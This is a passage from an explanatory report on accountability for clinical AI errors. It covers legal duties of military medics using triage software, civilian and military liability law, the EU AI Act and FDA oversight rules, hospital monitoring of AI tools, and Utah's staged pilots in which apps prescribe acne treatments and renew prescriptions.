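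Junior doctors in Sydney were more willing to share the blame. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% said the clinician alone was responsible for harm involving AI, and 48% said the clinician shared responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. The other 14% named the hospital and developer together. Nobody held the developer solely responsible. These opinions do not determine legal liability, but they may affect whether a doctor challenges a claim or reports a software fault.

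In a *JAMA Health Forum* article summarised by Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that hospitals and other healthcare organisations should do more of the work of deciding when to trust AI. They think physicians face an almost superhuman burden because they must avoid relying on AI too much or too little, often without knowing when or why it fails. They add that studies consistently find that people regard physicians as more liable than hospitals, AI companies or regulators.

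They propose that organisations give doctors checklists and guidelines for evaluating AI output, and record patients' outcomes to find out where the system does well or badly. Teams of doctors, managers, engineers and lawyers would refine this guidance, and doctors would practise with the system in simulations. The record-keeping is the strongest part of the proposal, because pooled results could reveal weaknesses that no single doctor sees enough patients to notice, such as the diabetes software's lower accuracy for some ethnic groups.

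Such records would also change who is easier to blame. If the hospital had warned its doctors that the software gives poor insulin advice for a certain group of patients, a doctor who followed that advice without a further check would find it harder to say that she could not have known. If the hospital had the figures and did not warn her, the patient would have a much stronger claim against the hospital, without having to prove the doctor careless.

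## How do military orders and the law of war change a medic's responsibility?

A military medic has duties to her patients and to her chain of command, and an automated system can bring those duties into conflict. Her commanders choose the system, set the triage policy and may order her to use it. But under the law of war, she may decide whom to treat first only on medical grounds, and no order can change that. She therefore has less control over the machine than a hospital doctor does, but firmer legal grounds for refusing some of its recommendations.

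A hospital doctor who distrusts a sepsis alert can complain to a committee or find another job. A medic can report a fault to her superiors, but she cannot pick another device or resign in the middle of a deployment, and disobeying a lawful order is an offence. Even her medical commanders may be unable to change software that a company owns. Donham (2023), a US Army officer, notes in *It's Not Just About the Algorithm* that changing a US government contract can take a few weeks to several months. Donham thinks medical algorithms need changes within hours or days, and therefore wants the government to own them.

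### Only medical reasons

Every state has joined the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects wounded and sick soldiers on land. Article 12, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention I* (1949), forbids treating the wounded and sick worse because of their sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Under the same article, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". If casualties from both sides overwhelm a medical unit, its doctors should first treat those whom a delay might kill or harm, whichever army they belong to.

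A medic can have medical reasons for not treating the worst injury first. After an explosion, she might pass over a man who would probably die even with an hour's treatment, and use that hour to stop three other casualties' bleeding. Her decision would still be medical, because she would be choosing by how much each casualty could benefit.

Gillard (2026), in a Chatham House paper on medical care in armed conflict, separates the duty to give care from the ban on discrimination. How much care an army must give depends on its resources and the number of wounded, but the ban is absolute. An army does not break the law by failing to transfuse an enemy prisoner when it has run out of blood, but it does if it gives its last unit to one of its own soldiers because of his uniform.

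Under US Air Force doctrine, deciding treatment on any basis other than medical priority, urgency or severity is an example of a Geneva Conventions violation. Violations can lead to the loss of a medical unit's protected status and to prosecution for grave breaches, the most serious class of war crime. But Article 12 forbids "wilfully" leaving the wounded without care, so a medic who follows a faulty ranking in good faith would not normally be a war criminal.

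### Orders that a medic may refuse

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions in wars between states, protects medical ethics more directly. Under Article 16, nobody may punish a person for medical work compatible with medical ethics, whoever the patient is. Nor may anyone compel medical workers to act against those ethics or the Protocol. The wording covers both military and civilian medical workers, and orders from their own side as well as from the enemy.

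The Protocol binds more than 170 states. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1998. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, and India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. Article 16 therefore does not bind an American medic's government as a treaty obligation, although the ICRC considers its main rules to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Article 12 of the First Convention binds her government in any case. Additional Protocol II contains a similar guarantee for medics in civil wars, and the ICRC's commentary describes that guarantee as establishing the neutrality of medical activities.

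Neither treaty mentions software, but applying them to orders about a triage tool gives fairly clear results at the extremes.

| Order to the medic | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Carry the device and read its output | Lawful |
| Treat casualties in the software's order unless there is a medical reason not to | Lawful if the software ranks by medical need |
| Keep to the software's order even when another casualty plainly needs help sooner | Conflicts with Article 12, and Article 16 protects a medic who refuses |
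| Treat one's own side first | Unlawful |

The difficult cases lie between the second and third orders, when the medic suspects an error but cannot be sure. Suppose the software ranks a man last, but she thinks he looks pale. If the software is well tested, an order to follow it in doubtful cases can be ethical, because a reviewer who acts on every suspicion can overturn more right answers than wrong ones. If nobody has tested it on casualties like hers, her commander has no good reason to trust its ranking over her judgement.

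Article 16 also forbids anyone to compel a medic to disclose information about her patients that she thinks would harm them, whether to the enemy or, unless national law requires it, to her own side. But some of the new devices disclose patient information without her approval. According to Lee and colleagues, the system in the British triage drone project sends casualties' vital signs and positions to medical teams at a command post as well as to the medic. That should cause no difficulty while only medical staff receive the data. If intelligence officers could also use the feed to locate wounded enemy fighters, the medic could no longer withhold their positions.

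### An AI that shares the medic's preferences

Medics in DARPA's In the Moment programme usually preferred an AI that matched their own priorities. The programme measures two preferences that Article 12 rules out as grounds for real triage: favouring one's own side or unit, and ranking casualties by blame.

The law is clear when one injury is plainly more urgent than another. An AI ranking that put a comrade with a broken wrist ahead of an enemy with a severed artery would violate Article 12, and so would a medic who knowingly followed it. She would be in violation even if the AI had copied her own preference and she trusted it more as a result.

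A preference for comrades is harder to judge when injuries are comparable, partly because designers may struggle to limit it to those cases. Suppose software scores urgency from 0 to 100 and gives members of the medic's unit 5 extra points. The medic should treat an enemy soldier who scores 72 before a comrade who scores 70, but the bonus raises the comrade's score to 75. The bonus would override medical need whenever the comrade was less than 5 points behind.

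The law is better read as forbidding the preference even if the software applies it only when two scores are equal. Article 10 of the Protocol forbids distinctions on any grounds other than medical ones and makes no exception for ties. Even when the wounds are equally serious, always treating the enemy second is an adverse distinction based on nationality, which Article 12 forbids. One could argue for the preference because medical reasons don't decide between the two casualties and the medic has to start with someone. But the software could break ties by lot, or by which casualty the medic can reach sooner, since neither depends on who the casualty is.

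If both casualties belong to the same army but only one belongs to the medic's unit, nationality is irrelevant. The case against favoring the one from the medic's unit then rests on the general rule that only medical reasons justify priority. That case is still strong, though less serious breaches of this kind are unlikely to reach a court.

Building the preference into software also makes it more harmful and easier to prove. A medic who treats her friend first in one close case may leave no evidence of why. Software would apply the same rule in every unit that used it, and investigators could find the rule in the code.

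Blame is not a valid reason to treat one patient before another either. A man wounded by a bomb he planted has the same claim to treatment as his victims if he has stopped fighting. If he is still armed, the medic may reasonably wait until someone disarms him, because he is dangerous. Gillard adds that once medical staff have a patient in their care, refusing treatment would be incompatible with medical ethics even if he commits hostile acts.

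The programme's other two attributes, personal safety and whether to search or stay, raise fewer legal problems. The Protocol requires care "to the fullest extent practicable", which leaves room for judgement about both. An AI could lawfully copy these preferences if it applied them equally to everyone. If it advised the medic to cross open ground for comrades but not for enemies, it would again be discriminating.

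None of this makes the research improper. Researchers can measure such preferences without endorsing their use, and they have to study priorities on which medics differ to learn whether shared priorities increase trust. An army could even use the measurements to design training that corrects favouritism. But medics' greater trust in an AI that shares their priorities does not justify fielding one that discriminates.

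### Military necessity and a dial for risk

Some ethicists reject the rule. Ethik und Militär's *Caring for Compatriots* (2015) summarises Michael L. Gross's argument that a state at war may put military necessity first, and so treat its own soldiers before the enemy's, and those who could return to the fight soonest before other comrades. In another version of *Caring for Compatriots*, he adds that friendship among soldiers can justify treating comrades first, however severe anyone's wounds are.

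The argument from friendship explains why a medic might want to save her comrades first, but if medics on both sides acted on it, each army's captured wounded would be treated last. The argument from necessity is stronger when casualties far exceed the means to treat them. Donham cites an estimate that an Army corps of 90,000 soldiers could suffer about 50,000 casualties in eight days of large-scale combat, while its own medical brigade has about 350 hospital beds.

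Donham proposes letting users adjust how much risk a triage algorithm accepts, so that commanders can keep as many soldiers fighting as possible. Commanders could use such a setting to decide which lightly wounded soldiers the army evacuates. If a commander raised the acceptable chance of a hidden serious injury from 1% to 5%, a soldier with a 4% chance would return to his unit instead of going to hospital. That would expose him to more danger, but would not by itself put another patient ahead of him.

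The same setting could also move lightly wounded soldiers ahead of critically wounded ones for treatment. The Simons Center (2025) discusses this policy as "situational triage" and warns that it could kill or irreparably harm patients who need immediate care. The policy also appears to conflict with international humanitarian law. A medic would have a medical reason to spend two minutes treating a lightly wounded soldier first if that soldier could then help carry the others and so save lives among them, but not if the purpose were to send him back to fight.

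A medic who sees only the final ranking may not know which of these the setting has done. If a commander has set the software to favour soldiers who can fight, the medic could break Article 12 while believing she was treating the most urgent casualty first.

### Who could answer for a wrong decision

Donham imagines an isolated and overwhelmed junior medic who defers to an algorithm, and people die as a result. He asks whether the commander, the service member, the Defense Health Agency or the whole Department of Defense would be responsible, but does not list the company that wrote the software. He says the military has not fully thought the question through.

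Suppose triage software fills in a casualty's missing blood pressure reading with a typical value and marks him as able to wait, and he bleeds to death. Each person involved had a different chance to prevent his death.

| Person | What he or she could have known | What he or she could have changed | When he or she would deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | That the reading was missing, and how the man looked | Her treatment of this man | She noticed signs of shock and had time to act |
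| Medical commander | Earlier failures that medics had reported | Training, instructions and whether the unit used the software | He ordered medics to rely on it despite the reports |
| Procurement authority | How the tests differed from conditions in the field | The tests, the contract and the purchase | It bought the software without testing it on incomplete data |
| Developer | How the software handled missing values | The code and the warnings on the screen | It ignored the danger or failed to disclose it |

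The medic was the only one of the four who saw the casualty, but she had the least control over the cause of the error. As with the night doctor and the sepsis alert, her blame depends on what she could reasonably have noticed and done. The other three had more time, and the developer could easily have added an on-screen warning that the blood pressure was missing.

*AI is already in the theatre of war* (Prigg, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in conflict medicine a remote specialist, rather than the clinician on the spot, should take responsibility for the clinical decision. A chatbot would help the clinician follow a fixed set of protocols and would prepare a summary for the specialist to review. The specialist would have more expertise than a junior medic and perhaps more time, but would depend on what the chatbot and the medic had recorded. If the connection failed, the medic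 would have to act before the specialist could review anything.

Article 91 of the Protocol also makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The state may have to pay compensation if it violates the Protocol or the Conventions, for example by discriminating against enemy wounded. The article gives no remedy to a soldier whose own army made an honest mistake in treating him, so his claim depends on national law.

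### What an injured soldier can claim

American soldiers can rarely sue their government for negligence. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under its general law on negligence claims for injuries that service members suffer during activity "incident to service". Two of the three cases concerned military surgery, including one in which an Army surgeon had left a towel inside a soldier's abdomen. The court noted that soldiers already had a separate compensation system, which does not require them to prove fault.

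Congress made a limited exception in December 2019, after a campaign by Richard Stayskal, a Green Beret whose lung cancer military doctors had failed to diagnose. Service members can now file a malpractice claim with the Defense Department, which decides it without a trial. The exception covers military hospitals and clinics but not aid stations, ships or deployed units. A soldier could therefore claim if a radiologist at a US military hospital negligently accepted an AI's wrong reading of his scan, but the family of the man who bled to death in the field could not.

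Even in a hospital, the claimant must show that a member of the medical staff was negligent. A decision to buy poorly tested software would probably not qualify, so the process focuses on the clinician, as civilian negligence law does. She would not have to pay damages, because a 1976 statute protects military medical staff from personal lawsuits over their work, but she could be disciplined and her career could suffer.

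The family could try to sue the developer, since *Feres* protects only the government and its personnel. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If the government owned the software, as Donham proposes, faults would be quicker to correct, but an injured soldier might have no company to sue.

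British law makes it easier for soldiers to challenge decisions about equipment. A 1947 Act prevented them from suing the Crown over most injuries in service, but Parliament lifted the bar in 1987 for injuries after that. The courts still recognise combat immunity, under which the government owes soldiers no duty of care for what its forces do in active fighting. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that claims over the equipment and training of soldiers killed in Iraq could go to trial. The majority held that combat immunity did not automatically cover decisions made far from the battlefield.

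A British family could therefore argue that the Ministry of Defence was negligent in buying triage software without adequate tests. The family might still lose, because the majority also warned courts against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Soldiers and their families can separately claim under a compensation scheme that does not require proof of fault, so a payment does not establish who should have fixed the software.

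### Do defence policies on AI cover medicine?

Directive 3000.09, the best-known US policy on autonomy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, which the Defense Department revised in 2023, applies to weapons and does not cover medicine, including machines such as pumps that give patients fluids.

The department's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, also cover non-combat uses. *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The responsible principle requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the AI they use. The governable principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system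 that behaves in unintended ways. Neither requires a medic to approve each decision, so a closed-loop pump could comply with both if she could switch it off.

Oniani and colleagues want to extend these principles to civilian medicine and add others, such as privacy, empathy and autonomy. They also warn that accountability may be lacking in both settings when operators or clinicians do not directly control what an AI does. In health care, they think developers should be accountable as well as clinicians, since developers produce the recommendation and clinicians decide how to use it.

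Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They too extend beyond weapons, and Lee and colleagues treat them as minimum requirements for their triage drone. Their checklist requires engineers to document data sources and algorithms so that reviewers can trace why the system made a recommendation. The medic must be able to explain why she followed or rejected that recommendation.

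## Do rules that require a human supervisor give that person control?

Rules that require a human supervisor mostly give that person control over one case at a time. The main rules either let a clinician reject an output or require her to review it, while the maker, the hospital or a regulator keeps the power to change or withdraw the system. Some rules also place fewer requirements on the maker because a clinician reviews the output.

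### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has two articles on the supervision of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 14 applies to the maker, who must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
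- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The last two are real powers, but the article grants only case control, meaning control over one patient at a time. The endocrinologist could reject the flag on the thyroid nodule, and a nurse could halt an infusion pump, but the pump would run the same way for the next patient.

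Article 14's duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice still misled the trained physicians. Article 14 also does not expressly require makers to measure how many errors overseers catch.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. According to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an overview by the consultancy Cognizant, a hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities.

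That is system control, but the hospital holds it. How much control the ward doctor has depends on what the hospital means by "authority". The article does not specify whether she can dismiss only a single sepsis alert or switch off the software for the whole ward.

The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate one death but may be too short to reveal a pattern. If the software missed two patients on beta-blockers a year, six months of logs would contain about one such case.

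These duties do not yet bind makers or users of medical AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, including most medical devices that use AI. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a medic using a battlefield triage tool may never benefit from either article.

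These duties also do not settle who is to blame for an error. Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* that the Act's documentation and logging requirements make it possible to trace an error afterwards. But they also cite a 2024 article which found that regulations do not clearly define whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is ultimately responsible.

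### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can help exempt software from federal regulation. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with the usual kinds of medical information, and it must support a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

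The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, notes that the FDA, in its guidance, expects clinicians to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". Price thinks this leaves much of the governing of medical AI to individual clinicians.

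The thyroid tool reads images, so it would still be a device. A program that reads a patient's notes and recommends a drug could escape regulation if it displayed its reasons and sources clearly enough. That would give the doctor information but no new power over the software. Whether she could review the basis of a recommendation would also depend on her workload, because a page of reasons that takes four minutes to read is of little use to a doctor with 60 patients.

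Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert that the FDA had not reviewed or cleared. Because hospitals used it as decision support, only the hospitals governed it. In an independent test, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, adds that the alert could have created a substantial burden of alarms. Carefully reviewing every alarm would not have helped a doctor find the patients the model missed.

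FDA clearance would not necessarily have solved the problem, because a doctor who assumes that a cleared AI device has been shown to help patients will usually be wrong. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025, which found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some studies, but the usual route to clearance requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an existing one.

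The table compares the rules by what they give the supervisor. The Texas law in the last row, Senate Bill 1188, requires health workers to review AI-generated records closely, according to *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* by Ulizio, Dua and colleagues.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What the supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The maker | Case control and a way to stop the system |
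| AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital | Whatever authority the hospital assigns; the hospital has system control |
| FDA guidance | A maker that wants to stay outside device regulation | Information with which to review the output |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | The clinician | A duty to review |

### Does the requirement make bad systems acceptable?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that such rules move the burden of safety from developers to doctors. Regulators borrowed the idea of keeping a person in the loop from engineering and applied it to clinicians who already work at the limits of their time and attention. This approach works only if those clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time.

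In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. He argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer when someone asks whether an algorithm is safe, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when it fails.

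Experiments on clinicians support the first step fairly well. The second is harder to test because it is a claim about how institutions behave. It would be true of a hospital that bought a weak sepsis alert only because doctors would be checking it. If the hospital would have bought the alert anyway, the claim would be false, since the doctors' check might be inadequate but would not have made things worse. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, also describes human oversight in health care as symbolic reassurance more than real protection.

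Defenders of human review can reply that an imperfect check is better than none. When dermatology physicians had first answered correctly and CORA then gave them a wrong answer, they kept their own about two thirds of the time. Price accepts that clinicians can correct errors and adjust for circumstances that a machine does not take into account.

A clinician can also ask what the patient wants. Suppose the endocrinologist's patient is 84, has severe heart failure and does not want surgery whatever a biopsy shows. A biopsy would be pointless even if the tool had correctly flagged the nodule as suspicious, so the clinician would need to have this conversation even with a perfectly accurate tool.

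Both replies are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but they do not justify treating her presence as evidence that the software is safe, the practice Green and Toro-Tobon object to. A regulator could require the maker to prove that the tool works and still leave the biopsy decision to the patient and her doctor. Similarly, Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

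### What happens after a hospital switches the software on

A system that was safe when a hospital installed it can become less accurate as the patients, the records or the software change. Somebody has to watch for this, and the clinicians who use the system every day are obvious candidates.

Clinicians seldom seem to have a formal role in overseeing AI once it is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch.

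Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live goes further than the finding. Twelve studies are a small sample, and researchers who write about building and launching a tool may not describe the committee that later receives complaints about it. Doctors in those hospitals could still reject individual outputs. The studies reported no way for the doctors' experience to reach the people who could change the software.

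The published guidance may be part of the reason. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support tools and found that none suggested a role for health professionals in monitoring a product after release. A hospital could therefore follow one of these frameworks exactly without ever asking its doctors about the software's errors.

Continuous oversight is possible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic records. Its developers combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. They say working examples like theirs are rare, although another team has reviewed 35 governance frameworks. Hospitals may also monitor the wrong things. One programme they cite followed AI note-taking software through 8,527 patient visits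 and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate.

Evidence on the hospital committees that are supposed to govern AI comes mainly from surveys and interviews. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a report based on interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in mid-2026. Of the organisations that used other companies' AI, 92% said they had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for testing. Some organisations used "validation" to mean checking accuracy, bias and drift over time, while others meant only checking whether the tool fitted the workflow. Most cited efficiency and productivity when they judged a tool's value.

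Clinicians often do not know their hospital's rules, if it has any. In a March 2026 survey of 355 US physicians and nurses, reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those who knew of a policy, 22%, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, said it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. The survey was released by Wolters Kluwer Health, a publisher that sells software to hospitals, but there is no obvious reason its commercial interest would have lowered the figure.

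Ulizio and colleagues interviewed 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates in Texas, who also described weak systems for validating and auditing AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether clinicians should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI. None of this research measures how often hospital committees have restricted or withdrawn a tool, which would be the best evidence that these committees have system control in practice.

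### Who would gain which power

Proposals to strengthen oversight differ in whom they would empower, and some would give the supervisor nothing.

| Proposal | Who gains power | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to suspend a tool | A named clinician or committee | Take it out of use for everyone | Patients also lose its correct output |
| Protected override | The clinician treating the patient | Reject an output without extra paperwork or fear of discipline | The tool makes the same error with the next patient |
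| Local audit | The hospital | Find errors among its own patients | Small hospitals lack staff and data |
| Error reports that the vendor must answer | Clinicians who report faults | Obtain an explanation or a correction | The vendor still decides what to change |
| A part in design | The clinicians or medics consulted | Influence thresholds, displays and warnings | Later users inherit their choices |
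| Shared liability | Patients and clinicians | Recover some costs from the maker | It gives nobody control of the system |
| Autonomous operation | The maker or institution, which answers for harm | Run the tool without individual review | Fewer people are in a position to notice an error |

The power to suspend a tool is the most direct form of system control, but giving it to every doctor would be risky. A doctor who had just lost a patient to a missed case of sepsis might switch off an alert that was helping many other patients. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that hospitals set triggers in advance for recalibrating, suspending or retiring a tool. Each tool would have named clinical and technical owners and a procedure for going back to an earlier version. The owners would monitor repeated overrides by clinicians, among other things.

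Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis every three months, and its alert normally misses 20% of them. The hospital decides to suspend the latest version if the alert misses 15 or more patients in a three-month period. By chance alone, that would happen in about one period out of 16. If an update doubled the miss rate to 40%, the alert would miss at least 15 patients in the first three months about 19 times out of 20. The hospital would have to count patients with sepsis from their final diagnoses, because a list of alerts leaves out every patient the alert missed.

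A protected override would help the endocrinologist most. A hospital could require the same short note whether she accepted or rejected the flag, and promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable disagreement. These protections could also encourage clinicians to reject good advice, as the clinical officers in Kenya often did, so the hospital would need to review a sample of both accepted and rejected flags.

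Many hospitals lack the resources for local audits. Price notes that smaller or poorly funded hospitals may have to hand the work back to their clinicians. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track changes in the product's performance while hospitals track safety in their own clinics. It compares this monitoring to the periodic reviews of doctors' work that hospitals already conduct, and warns that waiting for complaints or disasters is unlikely to be enough. Splitting the work this way succeeds only if the two sides share what they find, which privacy rules and incompatible records can prevent.

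Reviewing every output is impractical when a system produces a great many. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations between an AI coach and people in therapy. A clinician working full time would need about three years to read them at one minute each. According to the paper, constant review leads to errors through fatigue, while occasional unplanned review is likely to miss important failures. It advises clinicians to ask how reviewers select conversations and what changes when they find a problem.

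A hospital has the most power to demand such changes before it signs a contract. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build their four requirements for real oversight into every step from procurement to decommissioning, according to Duke Health. A contract could give the hospital access to error data, set a deadline for the vendor to answer fault reports, and let the hospital suspend the tool without a financial penalty. Clinicians who help design a tool could spot hazards even earlier, as medics might for the British triage drone. But doctors who join the hospital later will depend on the contract and on whoever enforces it.

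Shared liability gives makers a reason to fix faults, but it leaves the supervisor's daily powers the same. Price's long-term proposal would change the supervisor's job more. He wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, as if it were meant for places where medical expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of its decisions. Until AI tools can work this way, he wants clinicians to have limited and clearly defined roles. The advantage is that a maker could not count on doctors to make up for a weak product. The proposal's success would depend on whether the audits found errors soon enough and on who could act on them.

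### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot programme in Utah is moving towards that kind of autonomy in stages. On 5 October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health began prescribing treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and give their medical history. The app scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Under rules that officials call hard stops, it must refuse or refer certain patients, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

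| Stage | Physicians' review | What a reviewer can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription | Stop it before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 400 patients | Physicians check every prescription weekly, after the app has sent it | Contact the patient, up to a week late |
| Later patients | Physicians check at least 10% each month | Contact the patient, if the sample includes that case |

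The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the last check is monthly, though some accounts describe it as weekly. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says the app can advance only if reviewers agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no hard stops. The state must also approve the move.

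The first stage gives physicians real case control, but the app can reach 95% agreement even if fewer than 95% of its prescriptions are right. Suppose it chooses badly for 10% of patients, and a reviewer who has seen its choices accepts all the good prescriptions and half of the bad ones, the same share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. The reviewer would agree with the app 95% of the time, and the app would pass. The state could avoid this by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice.

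It would also help to know how often physicians agree with each other. If two dermatologists working separately would choose the same acne treatment for only 85% of patients, 95% agreement with an app would suggest that the dermatologists were deferring to it. An earlier pilot in Utah uses software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to slides from the state, reviewers in that pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

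How well the rule on hard stops tests the app depends on which patients enrol. If the app failed to identify one pregnant patient in ten, and three of the first 100 patients were pregnant, it would have a 73% chance of missing none of them. Reviewers who saw only the app's photographs and questionnaire could not catch a patient who had left out her pregnancy. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Such tests could include many more patients the app should exclude, but could not show how real patients fill in a form wrongly.

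Doctronic's results show what physicians can add by reviewing software's decisions before they take effect. The software recommended renewal in 72% of requests and passed the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Without this review, about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests would have gone to a pharmacy when a physician wanted more information. The state's slides describe the risk in these disagreements as generally mild.

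By the third stage of the acne pilot, physicians will be able to detect common errors but not rare ones. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious mistake each month, a 10% sample would include a mistake about once every ten months. Over a year, the chance of sampling at least one of the 12 mistakes would be about 72%. If reviewers recognised only half of the mistakes they saw, the chance of catching at least one would be about 46%. The state could improve the odds at no extra cost by sampling riskier cases more heavily, such as patients who scored just below the limit for severe acne.

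Patients will probably be the first to notice many problems. They have weekly check-ins with the app and can ask for a physician at any time. Relying on patients may be enough for acne creams, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. It would be a poor safeguard for a drug whose first sign of trouble could be a fatal heart rhythm.

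The power to stop the whole system lies mostly with the state, whose AI policy office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and the app then returns to full review by physicians. But this safeguard works only if somebody recognises the event and connects it to the app. Outside organisations will also examine the decision logs, so the state does not have to rely on the company's figures alone.

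Utah's medical licensing board has influence but no veto. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. Green warns about this kind of answer, which defended the pilot with a safeguard that the state planned to reduce. But physicians were in fact reviewing the renewals at the time, and they questioned some of them.

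The state declined to suspend the pilot, but it removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list and changed the test for reducing oversight. At first, the software could move to less oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each of its 192 drugs. Now each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own. Nolla met the board before starting its pilot, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

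Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. Michelle Mello of Stanford worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at the start. Nolla is already exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. The present agreement covers neither, so the state would have to approve both and decide whether to require a new first stage for each.

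The physician whose name is on the prescriptions may be in the weakest position. Every prescription is issued under a human prescriber's licence, even if no person has read it. She is unlikely to bear the whole cost of a lawsuit, because the company must insure against harm from the AI and may not broadly disclaim liability. But after the first 100 patients she is responsible for decisions she could not have prevented, and the state's published rules do not expressly allow her to halt the app. Utah could let her return the app to full review whenever she found a serious error, with the state deciding when it could advance again.
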